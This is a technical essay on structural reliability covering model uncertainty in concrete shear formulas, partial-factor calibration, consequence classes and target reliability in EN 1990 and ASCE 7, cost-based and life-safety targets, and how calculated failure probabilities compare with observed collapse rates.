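The shear formula underestimates strength by about 10% on average, so a factor of 1.17 is enough to cover its uncertainty, compared with 1.29 if it were unbiased. EN 1992-1-1:2023 combines this 1.17 with about 1.19 for the concrete, the position of the bars and smaller uncertainties to give a single factor of 1.4 for shear.

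Feiri and colleagues warn that the code's formula for adjusting partial factors can be unsafe. They tested it on a resistance equal to the product of three variables, with a total coefficient of variation of 0.20 and a partial factor of 1.60. The formula gave a β of 4.29, while simulation gave 3.57, a failure probability 20 times as high. But they used normal distributions for all three variables, and the formula is based on lognormal ones. With lognormal variables the exact β is 4.18, so most of the gap comes from the choice of distribution. For the code's own shear values, the exact lognormal calculation raises the factor only from 1.40 to 1.41.

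### The professional factor

In the American calibration of 1980, θ was one of the three ratios that multiplied the nominal strength Rn of most members:

R = Rn × P × M × F

The professional factor P is the same as θ, while M and F are the factors for material and fabrication (the dimensions of the cross-section). If the three are independent and their scatter is small,

VR = √(VP² + VM² + VF²)

For steel beams continuous over several supports, Galambos reports that the professional factor P averaged 1.06 in 41 tests, with a coefficient of variation of 0.07. The material factor M averaged 1.05 and the fabrication factor F averaged 1.00, with coefficients of variation of 0.10 and 0.05. The mean resistance is therefore 1.11 times nominal, and its coefficient of variation, VR, is 0.13. The professional factor contributes 28% of the variance.

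The professional factor varies least where the theory is simplest. Galambos gives it no scatter for a steel bar in tension, because the formula only multiplies the bar's area by a strength measured in the same kind of test. For plate girders, which are deep beams made of welded steel plates, VP is 0.05 in bending and 0.11 in shear, so shear strength is harder to predict than bending strength in steel as well as in concrete.

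The strength of reinforced concrete depends on the steel and concrete in too complicated a way for a simple product of factors to describe it well, so the National Bureau of Standards group used simulation. For each typical member, they drew random values for the material strengths, the dimensions and the model error, calculated the resistance, and repeated this many times. The coefficient of variation of the resistance, VR, was 0.11 for a typical beam in bending and 0.19 for a beam in shear with the minimum stirrups.

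### Counting the same scatter twice

Measured and predicted strengths can differ even when the formula is perfect. The gauges may be slightly wrong, or the concrete where the beam broke may be weaker than the test cylinders. The calibration already accounts for variation in concrete strength through the material factor. If this variation also remains in the model uncertainty θ, the calibration counts it twice, and members become heavier than the target reliability requires.

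The National Bureau of Standards group subtracted the unwanted scatter:

Vθ² = V²observed − V²measurement − V²specimen

For concrete columns, the observed ratios had a coefficient of variation of 0.064. The group attributed 0.02 to measurement and 0.04 to differences within the specimens, which left 0.046. This correction removed about half of the variance. For shear, it removed only about 15%, reducing the coefficient of variation from 0.125 to 0.115.

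The correction depends on uncertain estimates of measurement error. The group put typical errors at 0.02 to 0.04, and using the higher value would have reduced the result for columns from 0.046 to 0.030. The choice has little effect for a formula this accurate. Without any correction, VR for a typical beam in bending would rise from 0.11 to 0.12, and the total partial factor would rise by less than 3%.

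*Reliability analysis and partial safety format calibration* (Yu, 2023) accounts for measurement error within a Bayesian analysis, which updates prior assumptions with the test results to estimate the mean and scatter of θ.

Some formulas already contain a safety margin because they follow the lower edge of the test results rather than their average. A code that then applies a safety factor can count that margin twice. Dividing by μθ gives credit for the margin if the committee estimates μθ correctly. *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023) puts the classical American shear formula about 65% below the average of the tests. The smaller Toronto beams showed no such margin against the 2014 American formula.

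### Small specimens and large structures

Laboratories mostly test small beams because large ones are expensive. According to Collins and colleagues, the beams used to develop the American shear rules of 1963 had an average effective depth of only 340 mm, and the 2014 rules were essentially the same. Even in recent databases, only 4% of shear tests involve effective depths above a metre.

The Toronto researchers tested 20 specimens over a much wider range of sizes. The table shows θ for six of them, all without stirrups, under the two 2014 codes.

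| Effective depth (mm) | θ, Canadian code | θ, American code |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| 450 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| 925 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| 1,400 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 1,890 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 3,840 | 1.01 | 0.38 |

The last row is the 4-metre strip. Its American ratio is 0.38 rather than 0.26 (685/2,615) because the ratio includes the shear from the strip's own weight.

If a committee had only the nine Toronto specimens that had no stirrups and were at most 450 mm deep, the American formula would look good, with a mean of 0.99 and a Vθ of 0.11. Even if the committee gave model error the full sensitivity factor of 0.8, the partial factor would be only 1.4. The design resistance of the 4-metre strip would then be 0.71 times the prediction, but its actual strength was 0.38 times the prediction.

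A larger factor is a poor remedy for such a trend. A factor of 2.6 is needed to reduce the strip's design resistance to its actual strength, but the same factor would make the 110 mm slab more than three times as strong as its design resistance. A formula that includes the size effect solves the problem without penalising thin slabs. The Canadian results show that this is possible, though all the Toronto beams came from the same laboratory and concrete supplier.

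### Why a factor does not transfer between formulas

Over all 20 Toronto specimens, θ has a mean of 1.08 and a coefficient of variation of 8.7% for the Canadian formula, compared with 0.82 and 29% for the American one. If model error were the only uncertainty in resistance, the lognormal calculation would give partial factors of about 1.2 for the Canadian formula and 3.0 for the American one. Both calculations use the same beams, so the difference comes from the formulas, and a designer cannot use one code's shear factor with the other code's formula.

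The statistics also depend on which tests the database includes. Before the 1980 calibration, another study estimated a Vθ of 0.15 for shear instead of 0.115, using a different strength theory and mostly beams with the load closer to the support. Using concrete from a single supplier may also make the results too favourable. In an international database of 784 shear tests, Xu and colleagues found only nine beams deeper than 1.75 metres. The strengths of these nine varied by 22%, even after adjustment for concrete strength and the amount of steel.

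The committee for EN 1992-1-1:2023 calibrated the factor of 1.4 for punching, but the code also applies it to ordinary shear in members without stirrups. The formulas for punching and ordinary shear both come from the critical shear crack theory, which relates strength to the opening of the crack, so there is reason to expect similar errors. However, punching tests cannot establish how accurate the formula for ordinary shear is.

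Even within one theory, the error statistics for one part of a model do not apply to the whole model. One part of the punching model predicts how far a slab rotates under a given load, and the other predicts the load it can carry at a given rotation. The slab fails where the two predictions meet. Since rotation increases with load but reduces strength, the error in the failure load is roughly a weighted average of the errors in the two parts. Yu found that the complete model can therefore be more accurate than either part. Some of this research went into the new Eurocode and fib Model Code 2020.

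### Finite-element analysis and the analyst's choices

Nonlinear finite-element analysis divides a member into small pieces and calculates how each deforms, cracks and crushes as the load increases. It can represent details that a code formula leaves out, but the analyst has to choose how to model cracked concrete, how small to make the pieces and when to treat a calculation as converged. Different choices can lead to very different predicted strengths for the same member.

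Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a beam 3.56 metres deep that the University of California, Berkeley, tested in 2021. They analysed it with three sets of concrete properties that they considered realistic. All three sets matched the measured compressive strength but differed in tensile strength and in the energy needed to extend a crack.

| Tensile strength (MPa) | Predicted load without stirrups (kN) | Error | Predicted load with stirrups (kN) | Error |
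|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 511 | 3% | 2,298 | 3% |
| 1.87 | 673 | 36% | 2,455 | 10% |
| 2.25 | 884 | 79% | 2,529 | 14% |

The authors knew the test result when they chose the properties, so the close match in the first row does not count as a successful prediction. The more useful finding is that stirrups make the predicted strength much less sensitive to properties that engineers seldom measure.

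Berkeley also held a prediction contest, with 59 entrants. The winner's prediction was within 2.7% of the failure load of the member without stirrups. Xu and colleagues call such contests a lottery because the organisers, like those in Toronto, did not supply the concrete's tensile strength or cracking energy. They put the chance of a single entry coming this close at 0.9%, as a best estimate. If the 59 entries were independent, there would be about a 41% chance of at least one coming this close, so the win is weak evidence for the winner's method.

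The spread of predictions still matters for codes despite this criticism. Designers also normally know only the specified compressive strength, and they cannot wait for a test to show whose calculation was right. The contests therefore give a realistic picture of the uncertainty in design, although they exaggerate the error of a good model with complete data.

de Putter, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of the resistance modeling uncertainty*, distinguish these two situations. Between-model uncertainty applies when an analyst picks any reasonable method without first checking it against similar tests. They cite a review of blind contests in which the predictions had a coefficient of variation of about 5% for ductile bending failures and up to 40% for brittle shear failures. Within-model uncertainty is the scatter of one fixed method over a set of relevant tests.

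To measure the second kind, they applied 19 methods to 101 concrete beams, a total of 1,919 simulations. They used the same software throughout and derived the other concrete properties from compressive strength by the same rules, so the differences came from the modelling choices. One choice was whether the direction of a crack stays fixed once it forms or rotates as the stresses change. Rotating-crack models worked well for the more ductile failures of beams with stirrups, and fixed-crack models worked better for the brittle failures of beams without them. Methods that suited the type of beam and predicted the right kind of failure had relatively little scatter.

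fib Model Code 2020 takes this approach to finite-element analysis. Analysts define their method in full, test it against experiments on similar members and use the resulting statistics in the safety check. The benefit can be large. If model error were the only uncertainty in resistance and the predictions were right on average, a β of 3.8 would require a partial factor of about 1.2 for a coefficient of variation of 5% and about 3.5 for 40%. But the deepest of the 101 beams had an effective depth of only about 1.7 metres, so they could not validate a method for a slab as thick as the one in Toronto.

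## Safety targets for structures whose failure would do more or less harm

Most of the calibrations so far have used a single target β for ordinary buildings. But the same roof beam could be used in a barn, an office block or a grandstand, and its collapse would do far more harm above a crowd of spectators than above hay bales. Codes therefore set a higher target β where a failure would do more harm. Code writers have to decide how much higher it should be and find a simple rule that achieves the difference.

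### Consequence classes in EN 1990

EN 1990 has three consequence classes. CC1 includes farm buildings, CC2 includes homes and offices, and CC3 includes grandstands and other crowded public buildings. The table gives the targets for each class, as listed in *Reliability required for heritage structures* (Holický, 2017), and the multiplier that the 2002 edition of EN 1990 recommends.

| Class | Roof beam over | β, 50 years | Failure probability, about one in | β, 1 year | Load multiplier |
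|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | a barn | 3.3 | 2,100 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| CC2 | an office | 3.8 | 14,000 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | a grandstand | 4.3 | 120,000 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

The designer applies the multiplier to all unfavourable loads, on top of the usual partial factors. If the roof has a characteristic weight of 1.0 kilonewton per square metre and a characteristic snow load of 1.5, the office beam must carry 1.35 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.6, the barn beam 3.24 and the grandstand beam 3.96. The grandstand beam is therefore 22% stronger than the barn beam, which is supposed to make its failure almost 60 times less likely.

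*EN 1990 'Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design'* (Formichi, 2025) describes the changes in the 2023 edition. The new edition adds a lowest consequence class, CC0, and a highest, CC4, and lets designers use rules other than the Eurocodes for CC0 structures. It leaves the choice of safety targets to national authorities. Because the targets do not account for gross human error, a new annex covers the quality of design, checking, construction and inspection.

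In seismic design, the consequence class changes which earthquake the designer considers. The Joint Research Centre (2025) gives return periods for checking that a building does not come close to collapse: 800 years for CC1, 1,600 years for CC2, and 2,500 or 5,000 years for CC3, which has two subclasses for this purpose.

### What a multiplier of 1.1 achieves

The same multiplier does not raise β equally for every beam. If strength and load are both lognormal, making a beam 10% stronger raises β by about

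ln(1.1) / √(VR² + VQ²)

where VR and VQ are the coefficients of variation of resistance and load effect. The step between classes is 0.5, which this formula gives only when the combined scatter is 19%. The table applies it to the resistance statistics in a case study by Köhler.

| Material | VR | Rise in β if VQ is 0.15 | Rise in β if VQ is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel | 0.086 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
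| Glued-laminated timber | 0.180 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Reinforced concrete | 0.227 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The higher load scatter is typical of a light roof under snow. If a steel roof beam designed for an office just meets its target reliability index of 3.8, the same beam designed for a grandstand reaches only about 4.1. This means 1 failure in 48,000 instead of its target of 1 in 120,000.

In Köhler's own calculation, which used a variable load resembling wind, the differences in reliability between classes were also smaller than the targets require. Changing the proportions of permanent and variable load changed β by about as much as the difference between CC1 and CC3. A heavy office roof could therefore be more reliable than a light grandstand roof, even though the office is in a lower class.

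Separate multipliers for each type of load would come closer to the targets. With the fixed sensitivity factors of EN 1990, the design-value formula for a lognormal load gives a multiplier of about 1.12 for snow and 1.02 for the weight of concrete. But designers would have more numbers to handle, and the existing factors already miss the target reliability index by more than 0.5 for some ordinary members.

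### American risk categories

ASCE 7 has four risk categories. The barn is in category I, the office in II and a large grandstand in III. Category IV is for buildings that people need after a disaster, such as hospitals and fire stations. For loads other than earthquakes and other extraordinary events, the 50-year targets for categories I to IV are 2.5, 3.0, 3.25 and 3.5. To reach these targets, the standard increases the loads through importance factors or separate wind and snow maps for each category.

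Moving the beam from the barn to the grandstand cuts the target probability about 11-fold in the American standard and almost 60-fold in EN 1990. The American targets also depend on how a structure fails. The figures above are for failures that are neither sudden nor likely to spread. For failures that are both, the target reliability index is 1.0 higher in every category, the same as the difference between categories I and IV.

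There is a good case for setting higher targets for brittle failures than for ductile ones, because a sudden failure gives people no time to leave. Nordic recommendations from 1978, reproduced in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023), already did this. EN 1990 lists the type of failure among the considerations for choosing a target, but its three classes depend only on the consequences of failure.

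### Converting between one year and fifty

EN 1990 gives each target for two reference periods, the lengths of time over which engineers calculate the probability of failure. If the years are independent, a building survives 50 years by surviving each one in turn, so

Φ(β₅₀) = Φ(β₁)⁵⁰

This is how an annual β of 4.7 becomes 3.8 over 50 years.

The conversion fails when most of the uncertainty stays the same from year to year. As an extreme case, suppose that 1 beam in 1,000 has a hidden flaw and collapses in its first winter, while all the others last indefinitely. The 50-year probability of failure is 1 in 1,000. The formula converts this to 1 in 50,000 a year, but the actual risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year and zero afterwards.

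Real structures lie between these extremes. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, modelled two bridges, each with a β of 3.8 over 50 years. Self-weight made up 70% of the load on the concrete bridge and 30% on the steel one. The lowest annual β was 4.3 for the concrete bridge and 4.6 for the steel one. The concrete bridge was least reliable in its first year, because unusually weak bridges tend to fail early. That year accounted for about 12% of the 50-year risk, compared with 2% if the years had been independent.

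Designing the concrete bridge for an annual β of 4.7 would therefore make it stronger than designing it for 3.8 over 50 years, although the two targets are meant to be equivalent in EN 1990. To keep designs close to current ones, de Vries and colleagues propose minimum annual β values of 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7 for the three classes.

Köhler gives a test for whether the simple conversion is accurate enough. The engineer adds up the squared sensitivity factors of all the variables that do not change with time. If the total is below about 0.5, the dependence between years makes little difference. The error can be small even slightly above that level. In a typical case that de Vries and colleagues calculated, the total was 0.57 and the annual β was 4.62, compared with 4.68 for independent years.

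Annual targets expose dangerous years that a 50-year total can hide. A steel bridge with metal fatigue is very reliable when new and much less so near the end of its life. Annual targets also help with temporary structures. For a stand meant to last ten years, EN 1990 does not specify whether to keep the annual target or apply the 50-year target to the ten years. For class CC2, the second choice allows more than five times the probability of failure. Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, avoid the problem by deriving annual targets from costs, independently of the design life.

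### The level of safety with the lowest total cost

Targets taken from past practice reveal what society has accepted, but not whether the money was well spent. The economic approach adds the cost of construction to the expected cost of failure and looks for the lowest total. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple version:

C = C₀ + C₁X + nCfPf

C₀ is the fixed cost of the structure, X the amount of strength the designer adds and C₁ the cost of each unit of it. Pf is the annual probability of failure, Cf the cost of a failure and n the number of years. Vrouwenvelder assumes that Pf = exp(−X/a), where the constant a measures how much strength it takes to reduce the risk. Each tenfold cut in Pf then costs the same amount, 2.3aC₁. Setting the derivative of C with respect to X to zero gives the best probability:

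Pf = aC₁ / (nCf)

Suppose the collapse of the office roof would cost $2 million and the building will stand for 50 years. If the annual probability of collapse is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss over the building's life is $10,000. Cutting the probability tenfold saves $9,000, and a second tenfold cut saves only $900 more. If each cut costs $2,300, only the first is worth making.

| Cost of a tenfold cut | Best annual probability | β |
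|---|---|---|
| $23,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 |
| $2,300 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 |
| $230 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 |

The optimum reliability index β is higher when safety is cheap, because reducing the risk further still saves more than it costs. A tenfold increase in the cost of a collapse raises the optimum as much as a tenfold reduction in the cost of safety.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of reliability specialists, used a more detailed optimization to set the table of annual targets in its *Target Reliability*. ISO 2394:2015, the international standard on structural reliability, contains the same table.

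| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

To find the column, the engineer adds the direct cost of failure to the cost of construction and divides the sum by the cost of construction. A ratio below 2 means minor consequences (typical of farm buildings), 2 to 5 means moderate consequences (offices), and 5 to 10 means large consequences (theatres). Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

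JCSS recommends a lower target when the coefficient of variation of load or resistance exceeds 40%, as it often does for earthquakes. The reason is that a highly variable load makes each reduction in risk more expensive. This offers an economic justification for the low 1980 earthquake target, which the American group had taken from existing designs.

If making the beam safer has a normal cost, JCSS sets its annual target reliability index at 3.7 in the barn, 4.2 in the office and 4.4 in the grandstand. The EN 1990 targets are well above these, at 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, and Köhler could find no documentation of how the Eurocode committee arrived at 4.7. From the office to the grandstand, EN 1990 cuts the annual probability of failure about 13-fold, and JCSS only about 2.5-fold. In the simple cost model, a 13-fold cut makes sense only if the grandstand collapse would cost 13 times as much as the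 office collapse.

The economic targets are also uncertain. With an interest rate of 3% and a 2% chance each year that the building becomes obsolete, the 50 years in the simple formula become 20, and the optimum for the office at $2,300 a cut falls from 4.3 to 4.1. Holický found that such rates matter less than the costs of construction, failure and extra safety. Those costs are also hard to estimate, and Köhler (2025), in *Target Reliability II*, acknowledges that structures are difficult to assign to the classes in the table.

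He has also suggested choosing partial factors directly to minimize total expected cost, without a target β. This would account for differences in cost between the structures a code covers. Committees would still need to estimate the cost of failure for each kind of structure, including the deaths it would cause.

### A limit based on the cost of saving lives

Minimizing cost could favour a cheap building that kills too many people. ISO 2394 therefore adds a minimum level of safety. Society should keep paying for stronger structures as long as the cost of saving one more life is no more than it is willing to pay. In the simple model, the annual probability of failure must not exceed

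aC₁ / (n × S × N)

where S is the willingness to pay per life saved and N is the expected number of deaths in a collapse. S comes from the Life Quality Index, which combines national income, life expectancy and the share of life that people spend working. Köhler stresses that S is not the value of a person's life. It measures what a country can afford to spend on small reductions in risk.

At an interest rate of 3%, the standard's values include about $3.5 million for Norway, $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali, adjusted for purchasing power. Suppose one person is likely to die if the office roof collapses, and a tenfold cut in risk costs $2,300. In Norway the limit is 1 in 175,000 a year, which is stricter than the economic optimum of 1 in 100,000. In Mali, with the same building costs, the limit is 1 in 2,400, which is looser than the optimum, so the optimum governs.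 People in poorer countries get a much weaker guarantee because the limit depends on what each economy can afford.

*Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* warns that limits based on the Life Quality Index may allow more risk to life than current designs do. For members whose failure could kill many people, the paper instead infers targets from the risks implicit in existing Eurocode practice.

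Vrouwenvelder describes another limit on each individual's risk of death, typically some multiple of 1 in 100,000 a year. If a collapse would kill a given occupant with a probability of 10%, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000, or a β of 3.7. This limit protects a lone farm worker as much as a spectator in a crowd, but it gives no extra weight to an accident that kills hundreds.

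Estimating N for a grandstand takes particular care. The crowd is part of the load on the beams under the seats, so these beams are most likely to fail when the stand is full. Köhler points out that the calculation has to include this link. Using the average attendance over the year would underestimate the deaths. The roof beam is different, because the heavy snow that loads it may well keep spectators away.

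### Measuring how far a beam falls short

β gives the chance that the load exceeds the strength, but not by how much. In *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025) propose a second index for the size of the shortfall. They take the average shortfall among the cases that fail and divide it by the standard deviation of the margin. The severity-aware index βS is the β at which a normally distributed margin would have the same result, E:

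φ(βS) / Φ(−βS) − βS = E

Here φ is the standard normal density. For a normal margin, βS equals β. The beam from the first section has a β of 3.12 and a mean strength of 200, and when it fails, it falls short by about 9 units on average. A distribution with rare, very large loads can have the same β and a much larger average shortfall. In one pair of simulations, both systems failed about 1% of the time, but the average shortfall was 1.0 in one and 2.1 in the other. The equation has no positive solution when E reaches about 0.80, and the method then puts the design in its most severe class.

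Leblouba and colleagues propose keeping the existing target for β and adding a second check based on βS. They define five severity levels, from mild (βS of at least 3) to extreme (βS does not exist). Level III, for a βS between 1 and 2, may be acceptable for ordinary structures, but critical ones should reach level II or better. A level III beam could therefore be acceptable in an office but need redesign in a grandstand, even if it met the β targets for both.

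Their main structural example has a β of 3.74 and a βS of only 1.28, because the live load has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being far above its usual range. But the calculation overstates the loads, because it multiplies the actual loads by the design factors 1.2 and 1.6 before comparing them with the strength. Almost all the failures it counts are members that could carry their real loads, so the example does not show that ordinary designs have this hidden problem.

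The new index also measures overload rather than harm, so a beam under given loads has the same βS whether hay or spectators are beneath it. A small overload can bring down a brittle structure, while a ductile one may survive a larger overload by shifting load to neighbouring parts. The index could help engineers notice rare extreme loads, but it cannot replace consequence classes or the American distinction between gradual and sudden failures.

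### Higher targets and assumed tails

The higher the target, the more the design depends on loads and strengths that nobody has observed. The table shows the design value of a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25 under three common distributions, using the fixed sensitivity factor of 0.7. The last column is for a 50-year failure probability of 1 in a trillion, or a β of about 7.

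| Distribution of the load | Barn, β = 3.3 | Grandstand, β = 4.3 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 158 | 175 | 223 |
| Lognormal | 171 | 204 | 326 |
| Gumbel | 178 | 218 | 374 |

Assuming a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal distribution raises the design load by 13% for the barn, 25% for the grandstand and 68% in the last column. Load records are too short to show which distribution is right, so the calculated β is least certain for the structures whose failure would do the most harm.

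The last column may apply in practice. Zhang and Toutlemonde (2020), in *Calibrating partial safety factors in line with required reliability levels*, consider exceptional structures that may need failure probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a trillion over 50 years. They show how to calculate partial factors for such targets and discuss combining the factors with other measures to achieve the required reliability.

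## Randomness and lack of knowledge in a calculated failure probability

EN 1990 sets a target annual failure probability of about 1 in 770,000 for an ordinary office building. Failures this rare can't be checked by watching a few buildings, so engineers have to calculate the probability. The calculation combines chance variation in snow, wind and steel with engineers' ignorance of how accurate their formulas and distributions are. The distinction hardly matters for a single beam, but it matters a great deal for a thousand structures built to the same design rule, because an error in the rule would affect them all.

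### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers call uncertainty aleatory when they treat it as randomness and epistemic when more knowledge would reduce it. The National Bureau of Standards group, which called the two kinds "inherent" and "modeling" uncertainty, distinguished them in 1980 by whether more information would materially reduce the uncertainty. Another fifty years of wind records would give a better estimate of how much the yearly maximum varies, but would not reduce that variation. A better model of how wind presses on a building, however, would reduce the error in the calculated load.

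After distinguishing randomness from lack of knowledge, the group combined them into one coefficient of variation by adding their squares. Where data were scarce, it estimated the scatter from the range in which experienced engineers expected about 95% of the values to lie. A range of 80 to 120, for example, implies a standard deviation of about 10. Most of the variance behind the final coefficient of 0.25 for live load came from such professional estimates, though a reader could not tell this from the coefficient alone.

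Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argue that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. It is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The category can therefore change, as with uncertainty about a column's strength, which is aleatory before the column is built and epistemic afterwards, when the strength is fixed and an engineer can drill out a core and test it.

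Some theorists go further and hold that all uncertainty is really lack of knowledge, a view cited by a committee on seismic hazard whose report the National Academies reviewed. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen keep the distinction for practical reasons. It shows which uncertainties further work could reduce, and it draws attention to a kind of dependence between failures that engineers may miss if they treat lack of knowledge as ordinary randomness.

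### One beam with an uncertain average strength

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the strength of a structure averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the reliability index β is 2.79 and the structure has about 1 chance in 370 of failing.

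This assumes that the engineer knows the averages exactly. Suppose instead that the average strength is probably between 45 and 55. If it is 45, the probability of failure is 1 in 99, and if it is 55, the probability is 1 in 1,700. The engineer can treat the average as one more normal variable, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and add its variance to the others:

β = 30 / √(10² + 4² + 2.5²) = 2.71

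The two kinds of uncertainty now give a single probability of about 1 in 300.

Li and colleagues object to blending randomness with lack of knowledge, because it can bias the analysis and mislead people about the result. When data are scarce, they prefer to report a range of failure probabilities. When more data will arrive, they recommend a model with one layer for randomness and another for the engineer's beliefs about the averages and standard deviations. A range shows how much an engineer could gain by learning more, but someone who has to decide now whether this beam is strong enough needs a single number, and 1 in 300 is the correct average over the beam's possible strengths.

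### A thousand structures built to one rule

Now suppose that a thousand structures follow the same design rule. There is a 90% chance that the rule is sound, in which case each structure has a failure probability of 0.00001. There is a 10% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the probability is 0.001. The average for each structure is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

This corresponds to a β of 3.7, and the expected number of failures among the thousand is 0.109. Both figures would be the same if every structure had its own rule, each with a separate 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance of several failures would be very different.

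| Number of failures | Chance with separate rules | Chance with one shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 14 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 38 |
| At least 5 | 1 in 8.6 million | 1 in 2,700 |

If the shared rule is wrong, the thousand structures will have one failure on average and a 0.36% chance of five or more. The rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the overall chance of five or more failures is 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,700. This is about 3,000 times the chance with separate rules. The chance of any failure is slightly lower with a shared rule, because most of the expected failures are concentrated in the one case in ten where the rule is wrong.

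These structures have no physical connection, and their failures are correlated only because nobody knows whether the rule they share is wrong. Evidence about one structure therefore changes the calculated failure probability of the others. If a particular structure collapses, the probability that the rule is wrong rises from 10% to 92%, and the expected number of failures among the other 999 rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

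A heavy snowfall can also bring down several roofs in one winter, but that load disappears when the snow melts, while a mistake in a design rule persists from year to year and affects each new structure until someone corrects it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen show how shared ignorance affects both systems with several parts and reliability over time.

The committee that wrote the rule has to consider the difference between the two cases, especially if five collapses would do more than five times the harm of one, for example by leaving a town without usable schools. β does not show the difference, because it is 3.7 in both cases. The probability that any one structure will fail is also the same in both, 0.000109, so the owner of a single structure can ignore the difference.

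### What the calculated probability means

Under the shared rule, the failure rate observed across enough structures would settle near either 0.00001 or 0.001, not near the calculated probability of 0.000109. That probability therefore cannot be a simple prediction of how often these structures will fail.

JCSS's *Annex D*, part of a set of standard probabilistic models, rejects the interpretation that N structures with an annual failure probability p will have about pNT failures in T years, because the data in structural design are almost always too scarce. The statement still describes what would happen if the assumed distributions were right.

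A more modest view is that β is only a tool for comparing designs. The National Bureau of Standards group called its probabilities "notional" for this reason. In the strictest version of this view, the absolute values have no meaning. A code that assumed larger standard deviations and accepted correspondingly higher failure probabilities would be just as good if it produced the same beams on average.

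Treating the failure probability as only a score fits the practice of calibrating a new code to an old one, but it rules out other uses. The economic method of setting targets multiplies the probability by the cost of a collapse, and the result is meaningless if the probability is only a score. JCSS also wants engineers to be able to update its distributions with new data, which requires the distributions to describe something real.

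JCSS therefore treats the probability as a degree of belief, based on the judgment of a group of experts as well as on data. It expects such probabilities to be correct on average over many decisions, as long as the experts are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. In the example, 0.000109 would be a good estimate if, among many rules that seemed equally trustworthy, one in ten proved wrong.

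Calibration to common practice is a doubtful safeguard against systematic optimism or pessimism, although JCSS considers it adequate. Past practice can show that a type of beam has been safe enough, but not whether its failure probability is 1 in 14,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Engineers can seldom tell from data which distribution is right, so JCSS standardises the distributions, which makes calculations comparable. But if the standard distribution for snow understates the probability of extreme snowfalls, every roof designed with it is more likely to fail than calculated.

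### Calculated and observed collapse rates

*Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) compiles calculated failure probabilities from 21 publications. The probabilities ranged from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion a year. Leaving out accidental loads such as earthquakes, the median was about 1 in 94,000. The observed frequency of collapse worldwide, without earthquakes and floods, was about 1 in 300,000, so the calculated median was 3.2 times the observed frequency. For bridges, dams and retaining structures, the ratio was around 2.

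The gap widens when earthquakes and floods are included. The calculated median rises to about 1 in 1,700. Proske and Schmid estimate that the observed frequency rises by a factor of 3 to 20, to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 15,000, so the calculated median is roughly 9 to 60 times the observed frequency. They give a range for this ratio from just below 1 to well over 20, but their upper observed frequency appears to be ten times too high.

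A ratio of 3.2 is surprisingly small given how different the two quantities are. A calculated failure means that the load exceeds the strength at one point in one member, which may not make anything collapse, whereas an observed collapse means that all or part of a building fell. The publications were also not a representative sample of buildings, and the comparison did not allow for differences in age or in the targets of national codes. It suggests that calculated probabilities are conservative on average, but it is weak evidence about any particular design rule.

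In *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, Proske (2019) found good agreement between observed collapses and calculations for real bridges. He also found that accidental loads, such as those from floods, were the main cause of collapse. A calculation that covers only traffic and self-weight could therefore match the observed collapse rate while omitting the main cause of collapse.

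Failure records for a single rule are even less informative. If the rule in the example were wrong, the thousand structures would still have a 37% chance of no failures. Observing no failures would therefore raise the probability that the rule is sound only from 90% to 96%.

### Human error

Engineers widely regard human error as the main cause of structural failures, yet most reliability calculations leave it out. JCSS excludes gross errors from its models and names them as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates. *Uncertainty in Structural Engineering* (2008) lists five broad sources of uncertainty: time, randomness, statistical limits, model limits, and human error.

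This makes the comparison for buildings harder to interpret, because observed collapses include those caused by mistakes. If mistakes caused three-quarters of them, the observed frequency of collapse from other causes would be about 1 in 1.2 million, and the calculated median would be about 13 times too high instead of 3.2 times. The calculation may overstate the risk from loads and materials, which would partly hide its omission of the risk from human mistakes.

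Few researchers have tried to calculate that missing risk. Three of the 21 publications covered human failure, and their estimates ranged from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 12 a year. Proske and Schmid are particularly concerned about the high collapse rates in some developing countries, which people often attribute to human error and lack of training. They argue that if this explanation is right, a safety concept that excludes human error is of limited use there.

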